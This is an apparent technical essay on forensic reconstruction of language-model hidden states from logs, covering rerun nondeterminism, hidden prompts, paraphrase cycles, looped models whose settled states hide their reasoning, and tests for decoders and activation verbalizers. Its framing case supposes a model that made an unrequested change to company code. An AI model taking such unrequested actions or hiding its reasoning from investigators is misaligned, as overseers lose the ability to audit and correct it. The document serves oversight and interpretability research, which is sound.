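The hard part is getting a complete log. Several things may be missing or wrong:

- *System prompts.* Every later token can attend to a hidden system prompt, so leaving it out changes the states from the first recorded token onwards.
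- *Reasoning.* Some models write out reasoning that users never see, or see only in summary. Those tokens were in the window too.
- *Images and tool results.* The log may contain a link to a web page that has since changed, or the name of an image file without the image.
- *Dropped context.* The system may have cut old text to make room. If it kept the cache rows for the remaining text, the deleted text still influences them, so the engineer needs to know what the system removed and when.
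- *Weights.* An outsider may not have the weights, or the provider may have served an altered version of a public model. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model. In its use of tools, some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version.

### Why two runs of the same text differ

Even with the right weights and a complete log, the recomputed states may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

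The order in which a chip adds numbers often depends on how many requests it is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, even with greedy decoding, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one input through Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts. That figure comes from the AI company Thinking Machines, whose *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to changing batch sizes. Adding numbers in the same order for every batch size removes much of this variation, provided the hardware and software stay the same.

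Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The least stable was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. On problems from a mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers had a typical standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero. Two runs diverge where the most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. At one such point, "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% in one run, but "have" led by 0.01 percentage points in another run.

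These figures overstate the engineer's problem. When a model chooses its own tokens, one changed token alters everything after it. The engineer feeds in the recorded tokens instead, so the text stays the same in her rerun.

Karvonen and colleagues ran experiments closer to her situation. They fed recorded texts through a trusted copy of the model and checked, at each position, whether the copy would have picked the recorded token given the same random seed. The copy ran on H200 chips with the vLLM software. The table shows how often the tokens matched, with at least 380,000 tokens per entry.

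| How the original run differed from the copy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Older chips (A100) | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different software (Hugging Face) | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights stored in four bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Different random seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Most tokens are so predictable that even a run with the wrong seed matched at least three quarters of them. An engineer who unknowingly used the wrong version of the weights could therefore see a match rate above 90% and think her rerun was faithful. Comparing hidden states is a more sensitive test. Karvonen and colleagues could detect four-bit weights from two to four tokens by comparing compressed versions of the hidden states.

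However, matching states don't show that the model wrote the text. Someone could write any text, run the model over it and save the resulting states. A forward rerun would reproduce them perfectly.

### How far recomputed states are from the originals

*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) compared recomputed states directly with the originals, using a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5 and 200 difficult science questions. After 1,025 to 5,080 tokens of each answer, Lorup saved the cache that the model had built while generating. Lorup then made a second cache by feeding the same tokens through the model in one pass. The model continued the answer from each cache with greedy decoding.

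| | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference between the caches, relative to their size | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Different next token | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Different continuation | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Different final answer | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

In bfloat16, the continuations that diverged did so after a median of 88 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, with 93 correct answers from the original caches and 95 from the recomputed ones, because nearly as many answers became wrong as became right.

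To check that the caches caused the divergence, Lorup swapped them between the two runs and changed nothing else. In all 24 divergent cases tested, and in another 43 with a later version of the model, each run then produced the text that belonged to its new cache. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) points out that small errors can have such delayed effects because they stay in the cache and influence every later step.

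With an error of about 1%, the engineer can probably still see which earlier text the model was attending to. The error matters more if she wants to know why the model made the unwanted change when two options were nearly tied.

She may be able to avoid the error altogether by feeding in the tokens one at a time, as in the original run. When Lorup did this, the new cache matched the original exactly in all 12 cases tested. Those tests used the same machine and software as the original run and only two models, both from one family, so the method may not work everywhere. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a bfloat16 rerun within the same process matched exactly at only 30% of positions. One attention routine caused the mismatches, and reruns matched at every position once it was disabled.

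Repeating a rerun isn't a sufficient check. Lorup's one-pass method gave exactly the same cache every time, but it was never the original one.

### What the generated text determines

Liu and colleagues (2024) examine what an outsider can learn from the text a language model generates. They believe their paper is the first to study the observability of language models as dynamical systems. Their first theorem extends the earlier point about a full window to a window the model has only partly replaced. After the model has generated t tokens, the observer knows the last t entries in the window.

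Suppose the window holds four tokens and starts with "the cat sat on". The model generates "the" and then "mat", so the window becomes "sat on the mat". An observer who has read only the output knows the last two tokens. After two more tokens, she will know everything in the window, but "the cat sat on" will no longer be in it.

The proof uses only how tokens move through the window, so it holds for any network and any deterministic rule for choosing tokens. For the same reason, the observer can't use it to learn anything about the network's internal vectors, which she can compute only if she has the weights. She is also guaranteed to know the window's whole content only after the model has generated enough tokens to fill it, which means 128,000 tokens for a window of that size.

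The theorem makes reconstructibility easy but doesn't establish observability. Liu and colleagues show that the output determines the initial state if it includes the whole original context, as a complete transcript does. Without that context, the generated text may still offer clues to the prompt, as in the inversion experiments, but recovery isn't guaranteed.

The guarantee also depends on the model feeding tokens back to itself. Liu and colleagues prove that some models that feed back vectors instead are neither observable nor reconstructible. Their proof constructs an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models.

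### Hidden prompts that leave no trace in the text

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when part of the input is hidden. They placed one of 100 tokens before a user's prompt, as a hidden system prompt, and had GPT-2 or Llama-2-7B generate up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding. The user prompts were 20 to 100 sentences from a collection of film reviews. For each user prompt, they counted how many hidden tokens led to exactly the same text. In a second test, each hidden prompt was the average of ten random tokens' vectors.

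| Hidden prompt | Largest group with identical text, GPT-2 | Largest group with identical text, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 35% | 20% |
| Average of ten tokens' vectors | 70% | 15% |

Within each of these groups, the hidden states differed even though the text was the same. If a provider picked one of the 100 tokens at random and GPT-2 produced the most common text, the observer would still have 35 candidates. She would have gained about 1.5 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the token.

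These percentages describe the largest group, so other outputs would narrow the list further. A stray token before a complete sentence is also much easier to miss than a real system prompt, which developers write to change the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues could usually infer the gist of a system prompt from the model's responses. Greedily decoded text also hides small differences in probability, so an observer with the full probabilities could probably separate most of the 35 candidates.

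The experiment is most useful as a warning about reruns. If the engineer's log lacks a short hidden instruction, she could rerun the model from the log with greedy decoding, get the recorded text word for word and still compute the wrong internal states. Matching text therefore doesn't show that the log is complete. Comparing output probabilities would be a better check, if she has any from the original run.

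### Rewriting that settles into a cycle

In all these cases, the old text stays in the log. But an agent that summarises its history to save space, and later summarises the summary, replaces the old text each time. If nobody saves the earlier versions, an investigator again has to infer them from the latest one. Each version depends on the past only through the one before it, so by the data-processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the original history than the previous version did.

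In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds in total. In each round, the model produced ten candidates for each text, and the researchers kept the most probable one.

The texts soon began to alternate between two versions. One sentence about the US Senate switched between saying that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection". To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated the edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, which is the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. They subtracted the average from 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, but their comparisons of all 15 rounds clearly show the alternation.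 Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86.

The cycle was hard to break. It continued when the researchers switched randomly between four prompts and between four models. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, increased the differences between versions, but the alternation continued until the text became nonsense. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the researchers substituted synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

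Some of this is lost information about the starting text. Wang and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase each new text and measured the probability it gave to the previous one, which indicates how easily someone could recover the previous text. This probability was low at first, then rose until going back was nearly as predictable as going forward. The early rounds therefore discarded most of the wording that was hard to recover.

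When a chain of rewrites enters an exact cycle, the final text can lose all information about which text came before it. Suppose a deterministic chain runs from A to B, then to C and back to B. Both A and C lead to B, so someone who has only B can't tell which of them came before it. Real chains involve random sampling and repeat only approximately.

Still, the study doesn't show that texts with different meanings converge. Each chain began with a different text, and the score only compares texts within the same chain. A thousand sentences could end in a thousand separate cycles, and it would still be possible to tell from each cycle which sentence it began with. Asking the model to paraphrase makes this outcome more likely, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve the meaning.

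The instruction also helps set the length of the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from the text before it, but the model can return to the version before that. When the researchers also showed the model this earlier version and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Their selection rule contributed to the cycle too, since choosing less probable candidates weakened it, though this preserved the meaning somewhat less well.

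### The telephone game

To find out whether different texts converge, researchers have to compare chains that start from them. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) did this with six models and 20 texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each model received a text, followed an instruction and passed only its new text to the next copy of itself, for 50 rounds. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, or to continue it. There were five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, or 1,800 in total.

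Perez and colleagues scored the first and last texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that remains, on average, after 50 rounds. The paper calls 1 − s the strength of the attractor and I/(1 − s) its position, where I is the intercept. Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.25. Texts that start at 0.8 and −0.8 then end at about 0.5 and 0.1, and further rounds would bring both towards 0.4. If each round shrank the difference by the same factor, that factor would be about 0.97.

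In every combination of model, instruction and property, the fitted line implied convergence. This is contraction in the sense used for the linear model, but it applies to averages of four measured properties and not to whole texts. Its strength depended heavily on the instruction:

| Stronger attraction | Weaker attraction | Difference in strength (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
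| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |

One chain began with an angry message accusing a former friend of lying and of sneering at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the text was politer but still mentioned the friendship, the accusation and Vietnam. After 50 rounds of continuing, it had become a tribute to someone who had died, and nobody could have worked out the original message from it.

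The instruction to continue removes the old text because the model passes on only what it adds. The three instructions also differ in other ways, so Perez and colleagues ran a further test with Llama-3-8B that varied only the permitted amount of change, from "very minor" to "radical". Allowing more change led to stronger attraction for every property except length. Much of what survives in these chains therefore depends on the prompt's instructions about what to keep.

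How well someone could recover the initial value depends on both the slope and how much the final values vary between chains that start from the same text. If they vary by 0.2 and the slope is 0.25, the error in the inferred starting value is 0.8, which makes the estimate nearly useless for positivity. A straight-line fit can also miss information. With the two Llama models, positivity ended up in two clusters instead of one. If texts tended to stay on the side where they began, as in a system with two basins, the final text would reveal the sign of the initial value but little about its size.

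## Looped models that are trained to converge

A looped model repeats a computation internally before it writes each token. An ordinary transcript contains nothing from those rounds, whereas an agent that keeps rewriting its notes produces text in every round that can be saved. Of all language models, looped models most resemble the engineer's linear example, because they apply the same update repeatedly, often from a random initial state.

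### Inside a looped model

*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes the usual design, which works as follows:

1. *Prelude.* A few ordinary transformer layers read the prompt and turn it into a set of vectors, e.
2. *Initial state.* The model fills its hidden state h(0) with zeros or random numbers, which contain no information about the prompt.
3. *Loop.* A block of layers updates the state R times, with the same weights each time: h(r+1) = F(h(r), e).
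4. *Coda.* A few final layers turn h(R) into next-token probabilities.

The block receives e again at every loop, which researchers call *input injection*. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used this design in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn can do more computation on a problem by running more loops instead of writing out more reasoning. Doing this work in the hidden state instead of in text is called *latent reasoning*.

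Ouro, another family of looped models, has a simpler design. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of both types in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*. Each stored 28 layers and ran 112 layers' worth of computation.

| | Ouro-style | Huginn-style |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the loop | None | 8 |
| Initial state | The prompt's token vectors | Random numbers |
| Input injection | None | At every loop |
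| Layers in the loop | 28 | 12 |
| Loops | 4 | 8 |
| Layers after the loop | None | 8 |

A Huginn-style loop can erase its initial state without losing any information the model needs, but an Ouro-style loop can't, because its initial state is the user's prompt.

### Why a contracting loop forgets its start but not its prompt

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the prompt supplies another number, e:

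h(r+1) = 0.5 h(r) + e

If e is 2 and the state starts at 0, it moves through 2, 3 and 3.5 and settles at 4. If it starts at 10, it moves through 7, 5.5 and 4.75 and also settles at 4. After 20 loops, the two runs differ by about 0.00001. With e at 3, both would settle at 6 instead. An engineer who reads the final state with an error of 0.001 can halve her reading to get e to within 0.0005, but her estimate of the initial state would be off by about 1,049, as in the fast direction of the linear model.

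The same argument works for a large block. If, for a given prompt, each loop shrinks the distance between any two states to at most κ times its previous value, where κ is below 1, different starts converge, as in any contraction. Because the prompt's contribution e stays the same at every loop, two more things follow:

- *Each run settles.* Every step is at most κ times as long as the one before. If the first step has length s, the state can move at most κᴿs/(1 − κ) further after R loops. It therefore approaches a fixed point h\*, where F(h\*, e) = h\*.
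- *There is only one fixed point.* The block would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged, but it has to shrink that distance, so the distance must be zero.

In a looped model trained to converge, the final state depends on the prompt but not on the initial state or the path it took, a property called *path independence*. If something disturbs the state halfway through, the remaining loops bring it back to the same final state.

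A real prompt has many tokens, and each token's update depends on the states of earlier tokens, which are still changing. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the argument still holds if every token's update contracts. The first token's state converges on its own. The second token's state then converges because the context it depends on is converging, and so on through the text.

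Input injection keeps information about the prompt in the converged state. If the prompt only set the initial state h, and every update replaced h with 0.5h + 2, the state would converge to 4 for every prompt. Labovich (2026) proves a more general result in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. Without injection, for almost all settings of the weights, a smooth looped network's fixed points are isolated and the prompt can't move them. The prompt can only select a fixed point by placing the initial state in its basin.

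Huang and colleagues compared looped models with and without injection. Training normally traces an error back through every loop, but they traced it through only the last two of five, which encourages the model to settle. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, on Wikipedia text. A small model with injection scored 22.3 after five loops and 22.7 after 64. A similar model without injection scored 1,046 after five loops and 37,860 after 64. They conclude that the training pressure to settle had erased the input in the model without injection.

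A loop can also converge without shrinking the differences between states at every step. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives an example with two numbers, u and v, measured from the fixed point. Each loop turns (u, v) into (0.9u + 5v, 0.9v). Every difference eventually dies out, but a starting difference of 1 in v causes a difference of about 19 in u after ten loops, and the total difference doesn't fall below 1 until loop 55. Buehlmaier found the same kind of temporary growth at the fixed points of small looped transformers. A stable fixed point therefore doesn't guarantee that the starting state has little effect on the result of a short run.

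### Which models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 mathematics questions. They measured how far each layer's state was from its value at the last loop. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops all settled quickly, but Ouro's kept drifting.

In the models that settled, the state still changed from layer to layer within each loop. For example, a block with one layer that adds 2 and another that halves the result has a fixed point at 2, but the state alternates between 2 and 4 within the block. Each layer in the trained models had its own fixed point, so the state went through the same cycle in every loop. This is still convergence, because the state returns to the same place after each full pass. Blayney and colleagues report that the vast majority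 of tokens, though not all, reached a fixed point.

They also tested untrained 12-layer models to separate the effects of design from those of training. None of the designs was stable without input injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but the arrangement of normalization layers used in Ouro remained unstable.

Ouro's drift over 128 loops doesn't show what its state contains after the four loops it normally runs. Each layer attended to the text in much the same way throughout the first eight loops. But before a model settles, it can retain differences that later disappear. If a difference halves at each loop, for example, about 6% of it remains after four loops.

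How close a model looks to convergence depends on the test. Huang and colleagues counted a token as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. By this test, the median token in a small Huginn-style model trained with an average of five loops converged at loop 7. But a state that changes by 2% per loop can still be far from its limit. If each step is 90% as long as the one before, the remaining steps add up to nine times the latest one, or 18%.

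A much stricter test required changes of no more than about one part in 100,000. Of 304 passages, 191 passed within the limit of 1,024 loops, and the text before the token under study typically needed 114 loops to settle. For the passages that passed, the token's final state was practically the same whether it started from random numbers or from zeros. This supports path independence, but only for runs far longer than the five loops the model normally uses.

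### Keeping only the end states

An ordinary transformer caches each token's keys and values once, but a looped model caches new ones at every loop. Huang and colleagues' models had one layer before the loop, two inside it and one after it, so five loops produced 12 sets of keys and values per token. To save memory, a system can discard the sets from all but the last loop, which leaves four. Normally, each loop of a new token reads the earlier tokens' states from the same loop, but after this change every loop reads their states from the last loop.

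This saving also tests whether the model depends on the intermediate states. If the earlier tokens have settled, replacing their intermediate states with their final states should change little. Huang and colleagues compared 1.6-billion-parameter models trained with different numbers of loops, testing them all with five loops. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP+ (programming).

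| Loops during training | GSM8K, full cache | GSM8K, end states only | MBPP+, full cache | MBPP+, end states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6 | 21.2 | 27.1 | 12.8 |
| Random, average 5 | 44.1 | 47.6 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| Learned distribution | 47.2 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 19.4 |
| Learned distribution, kept broad | 50.3 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 27.3 |

The model that always ran five loops lost more than half its score on both tests. The models trained on a broad range of loop counts lost little or improved. Their training required good predictions after many numbers of loops, which penalizes a state that keeps drifting. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance, but a fall from 50.6 to 21.2 is too large to be chance.

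Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which discarding the intermediate states hardly affected Huginn's GSM8K score but caused Ouro's score to collapse at four loops. This fits the finding by Blayney and colleagues that Huginn settles and Ouro doesn't.

The fixed-depth model used something in its intermediate states that it couldn't get from the end states, but this doesn't prove that the end states lacked the information. The model had never learned to read end states during its early loops, so the information may have been there in a form those loops couldn't use. In Lee's experiments with recurrent networks, a decoder trained at one step similarly failed at another even though the information was still present.

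In the stricter convergence test, a small model trained only at five loops also settled to a fixed point on 206 of the 304 passages, though the preceding text took a median of about 150 loops to settle. At loop five, it was much further from settling than the model trained at random depths. When Huang and colleagues froze the earlier tokens' states after five loops and let the next token settle, that token ended about 27% away from its true fixed point, compared with 3% for the model trained at random depths. An investigator therefore needs to know how close a particular run was to settling when the model produced its output.

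A good score with only the end states shows that the model no longer needed the intermediate states, but not that anyone could reconstruct them from what remained. This way of saving memory is a problem for the engineer, because the model deletes its record of the earlier loops as it runs.

### What a settled state hides

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that once a looped model's state has settled, several common methods that examine or intervene in the final loops can't determine how the model reached its answer. They call this *tail blindness*.

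Suppose two models receive the numbers 4, 7 and 5 and must give the running totals 4, 11 and 16. Model A works out one total per loop. Model B works out all three in the first loop. Both then leave the answer alone until loop ten. Three tests applied to the later loops would give these results:

- *Skipping loops.* If the engineer removes loop seven, both models still give the right answer. Every loop applies the same block to the same input, so removing one is equivalent to stopping one loop early.
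- *Comparing Jacobians.* Within each model, the Jacobian is the same at every late loop, because it is the derivative of the same function at the same state.
- *Tracing features.* A tool that identifies meaningful patterns in the hidden state finds the same patterns at every late loop, because the state hasn't changed.

None of these results distinguishes model A, which went through a sequence of steps, from model B, which didn't. This follows almost directly from the definition of a fixed point. If F(h\*, e) = h\*, running the block any number of additional times gives h\* again, but the equation doesn't restrict the states that came before h\*.

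The state of a real model rarely stops changing completely, but the result still holds approximately. If each late loop changes the state by at most ε, skipping k of them changes the final state by at most kε. When ε is smaller than the measurement error, the engineer can't tell a nearly settled run from a settled one.

To see whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks, determining at each position in a string of bits whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and adding 1 to a binary number. All 64 models solved every problem of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0% to 100%. Even among models whose training differed only in the random seed, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%, so they had evidently learned different ways to solve the task.

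The late-loop tests did not detect these differences. In all 50 models that solved enough longer problems to test, skipping a loop never changed a correct answer. The Jacobians of neighbouring loops were closely aligned in every model, and no measure of similarity between loops had more than a weak correlation with accuracy on longer problems. These results show that an engineer can't conclude that a model doesn't reason in steps just because skipping a loop does no harm.

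### Measuring the early loops

Zhang and colleagues instead read an answer from the state after every loop, using the model's own output layer. A position's *convergence time* is the first loop at which its answer reaches its final value and stays there. In the running-total example, model A's three positions have convergence times of 1, 2 and 3, while model B's are all 1. If the list were twice as long, model A's longest convergence time would double and model B's would stay at 1.

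Zhang and colleagues first tested this measure on a model that received one new bit per loop and so had to work in sequence. Its longest convergence time grew by exactly one loop for each extra bit. They then trained models on lists of rearrangements, such as ways of reordering four objects. At each position, the model had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The models that learned the task worked along the list like model A, at a speed that depended on their training. Those trained with one loop per item completed one position per loop. Those trained with half as many loops completed two positions per loop, and those trained with a quarter as many completed four.

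Among 16 models that differed only in their random seed, accuracy on longer lists had a correlation of 0.87 with this speed and −0.02 with the similarity between neighbouring loops. In another group, where some models had learned the task and others had failed, the similarity measure helped to separate them, but a measure based on the early loops did better.

An answer that stabilizes at loop five may reflect computation the model finished earlier, in a form the output layer couldn't yet decode. Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching* to check that the convergence times corresponded to real computation. They replaced the state at one position and loop with a state from another run, ran the remaining loops, and recorded which answers changed.

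The replacement never damaged answers at earlier positions. At later positions, it damaged only the answers the model hadn't yet computed. The boundary between finished and unfinished answers moved along the list at the speed the convergence times had indicated. This is good evidence that the model used earlier answers to compute later ones.

Both methods can show what a model did in its early loops only if someone records or reruns those loops. They don't recover anything from the final state. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test Huginn or Ouro, and their largest models had only about 25 million parameters.

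### When the end still depends on the path

The patching experiments also showed that trained loops differ in whether they recover from a disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced an answer that a model had already computed with a wrong one, one model restored the correct answer almost every time. Three others kept the wrong answer in at least 95% of cases.

They then copied the states for part of a list from a run on input A into a run on input B, at loop 16. The model that repaired errors went back to the answers for input B at 99% of the positions. One of the other models kept the answers for input A at 97% to 100% of the positions, so its final state depended on what had happened during the run as well as on the prompt.

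This second model behaves more like the line of fixed points described earlier than like a contraction to a single point. It can hold different values for the same prompt, so a change in the middle of a run can leave a lasting trace. If someone had tampered with the hidden state, the engineer might detect it by rerunning the prompt and comparing the answers. In the model that repairs errors, the tampering would have left almost no trace by the end. She can't tell which kind of model she has just from knowing that it stops changing. She would have to disturb some test runs and see whether the disturbance survives.

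### Reading latent reasoning from an answer

Suppose the model that made the unwanted change to the company's code was looped. The engineer has its answer and final hidden state, and wants to know whether it considered and rejected a safer option in its early loops. If the model had converged to a single fixed point, the final state would be practically the same whether or not the model had considered that option.

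A model can reach roughly the same final state without going through the loops. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the end state directly from the output of the prelude. They processed prompts with this network, followed by one ordinary loop, and then had the original model write the answers. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests fell from 60.0% to 55.5%. The replacement is imperfect, but it shows that a largely usable end state is weak evidence that the model went through any particular sequence of steps.

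An exception is a small looped transformer that Buehlmaier trained on a copying task. It gave the right answer only within a few loops of its training depth, and lost that answer if it ran on to its fixed point. The useful state in such a model occurs before the fixed point, so tests near the training depth may still reveal something about the computation. Running a model for longer to get a cleaner final state can therefore destroy the evidence.

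Intermediate states can be hard to interpret even when they are accessible. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn by translating its hidden states into tokens while the model did arithmetic. It found little sign of organized steps but didn't rule them out. Huginn also did much better on GSM8K when it could write out its reasoning. Translating hidden states into tokens might miss reasoning that isn't stored in a form resembling words, so the negative result leaves the engineer's question open.

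As with an ordinary transformer, her best option is to rerun the model forwards from a complete log, but for a looped model she also needs the number of loops and the initial state. An Ouro-style model starts from the prompt's token vectors, so she can get the initial state from the text. If the model starts from a random state, she needs the seed used to generate it.

Saving the seed takes only a few bytes, far less than saving the states themselves. Each state in Huang and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model has 6,144 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, storing one state per loop for 32 loops and 1,000 tokens would take about 390 megabytes. Developers could also remove the need for a seed by using a fixed initial state. In Part I, Huang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a random initial state, though they didn't measure how it affected path independence.

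If nobody saved the seed, the engineer can still rerun the model with a new one. In a path-independent model, the late states will nearly match those of the original run, but the early ones may be quite different. In the one-number example, a run that starts at 0 instead of 10 has a state of 2 after one loop, where the original had 7. Both runs end at 4, so she can't tell from the final states that she has used the wrong seed.

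## How to test whether a reconstructed state is evidence or a guess

If the engineer can't rerun the model, she might train a decoder, a second network that takes a saved output and returns an estimate of an earlier hidden state. The decoder will return an estimate even if the output contains no information about that state. In that case, a well-trained decoder returns the most typical state, which will often be right.

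Suppose the model's earlier state was pursuing the assigned task in 80% of past runs and working on some other problem in the remaining 20%. A decoder that ignores the output and always predicts "on task" is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about every run that drifted. A run with an unrequested code change may well be one of those.

Another decoder uses the output and identifies each kind of run correctly 75% of the time. It is less accurate than the first decoder, but it provides 0.12 bits of information per run, while the first provides none. The probability that a run had drifted rises from 20% to 43% when this decoder predicts "drifted" and falls to 8% when it predicts "on task". Training for accuracy alone would turn it into the first decoder, because a run is still more likely to be on task even when the prediction is "drifted". The engineer should therefore get probabilities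 from a decoder instead of a single answer.

### Six tests on the linear model

The linear model shows what different tests can detect. Suppose the true initial state was (0.5, 1.2, −0.7). After 20 steps, the engineer reads the final state with an error of 0.001, and her decoder returns (0.5, 0, 0). The first two tests below don't need a decoder, so she should run them before she trains one.

1. *Compare the Jacobian's singular values with the noise.* The ratio of surviving spread to reading error was 818 for h1, 0.001 for h2 and zero for h3, so the decoder's two zeros are guesses. A high ratio shows that small differences survive, but not that the decoder used them. The test also misses folding, as in the logistic map.
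2. *Search for two different states with the same output.* The states (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1.2, −0.7) lead to final states about a millionth apart. One such pair proves that her reading can't always identify the start, provided the model could really reach both states. If a search finds no pair, it may have looked in the wrong places.
3. *Compare the decoder with a blind one.* She trains a second decoder without the outputs, or with outputs shuffled between runs. For h1, the blind decoder is typically off by 1 and the real one by 0.0012. For h2 and h3, both are off by about 1. A tie means that this decoder learned nothing from the output, although another might, since decoders can fail when the information is intact. A win shows that the decoder uses the output on average, but any single answer may still be wrong. The blind decoder must also have everything else the engineer knows, such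 as the prompt.
4. *Run the reconstruction forward.* If it doesn't reproduce the recorded output, it is wrong, assuming that she has the right weights and inputs. If it does, it is only a candidate, because wrong inputs can reproduce an output too. Contraction makes this test weakest where she needs it most. Here, any h2 between about −1,000 and 1,000 would pass.
5. *Report the whole set of compatible states.* An honest answer would be that h1 was between about 0.498 and 0.502, and that h2 and h3 could have had any of their usual values. If there is a list of candidates, each should have a probability. She can check that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, but a blind decoder that always reports 80% and 20% would pass that check as well. The set also depends on her assumptions, and it can't include a state she never considered.
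6. *Alter the earlier state and see whether the output changes.* Raising h1 by 0.1 moves the final reading by 0.08, while raising h2 by 0.1 moves it by a ten-millionth. If the decoder's answer follows the change in h1, it is using the output. This doesn't establish what the state was in the original run, and an artificial change may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. In a looped model, she has to make the change early, because measurements at a fixed point can miss how the model got there.

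### Descriptions of activations in words

A guess is harder to recognize when the decoder writes fluent English. *Verbalizers* are language models that take another model's activations (the numbers in its hidden states) as input and describe them or answer questions about them. A verbalizer can give a plausible answer based on general knowledge from its training, while using little information from the activations.

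Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran the blind comparison on two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). Patchscopes inserts activations into a copy of the model with no further training, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The blind version received the original text but no activations, and answered questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral-8B, it averaged 68% and outscored both. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activations beyond what the text contains.

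They then trained a model on biographies of invented people and used questions about those people to test verbalizers that had never been given the biographies. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

| Biographies | Blind | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details typical for the person's name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Same details, shuffled between people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
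| Invented names and details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled data show that LIT's 72% score depended on guessing from names, although it looks like successful reading of the model's internal states. On those data, the verbalizers' answers matched the stereotyped details better than the details the model had learned.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, with a verbalizer that knew the invented people and a target model that didn't. The verbalizer still gave the right details 12% to 50% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't have contained them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the right answers may have been luck. In a related test, a simple classifier trained on activations scored only 18% to 38%, so the facts may have been hard to read from activations by any method. The results show that these verbalizers guessed, but other verbalizers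 may not.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million varied examples. They tested them on 20 models, each of which had learned to give hints about its own secret word without saying it. The word was absent from the text, so the verbalizer couldn't copy it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A verbalizer that always gave the same word would be right for only one model in 20, or 5%. This is good evidence that the verbalizer read something from the activations, although most of its answers were wrong.

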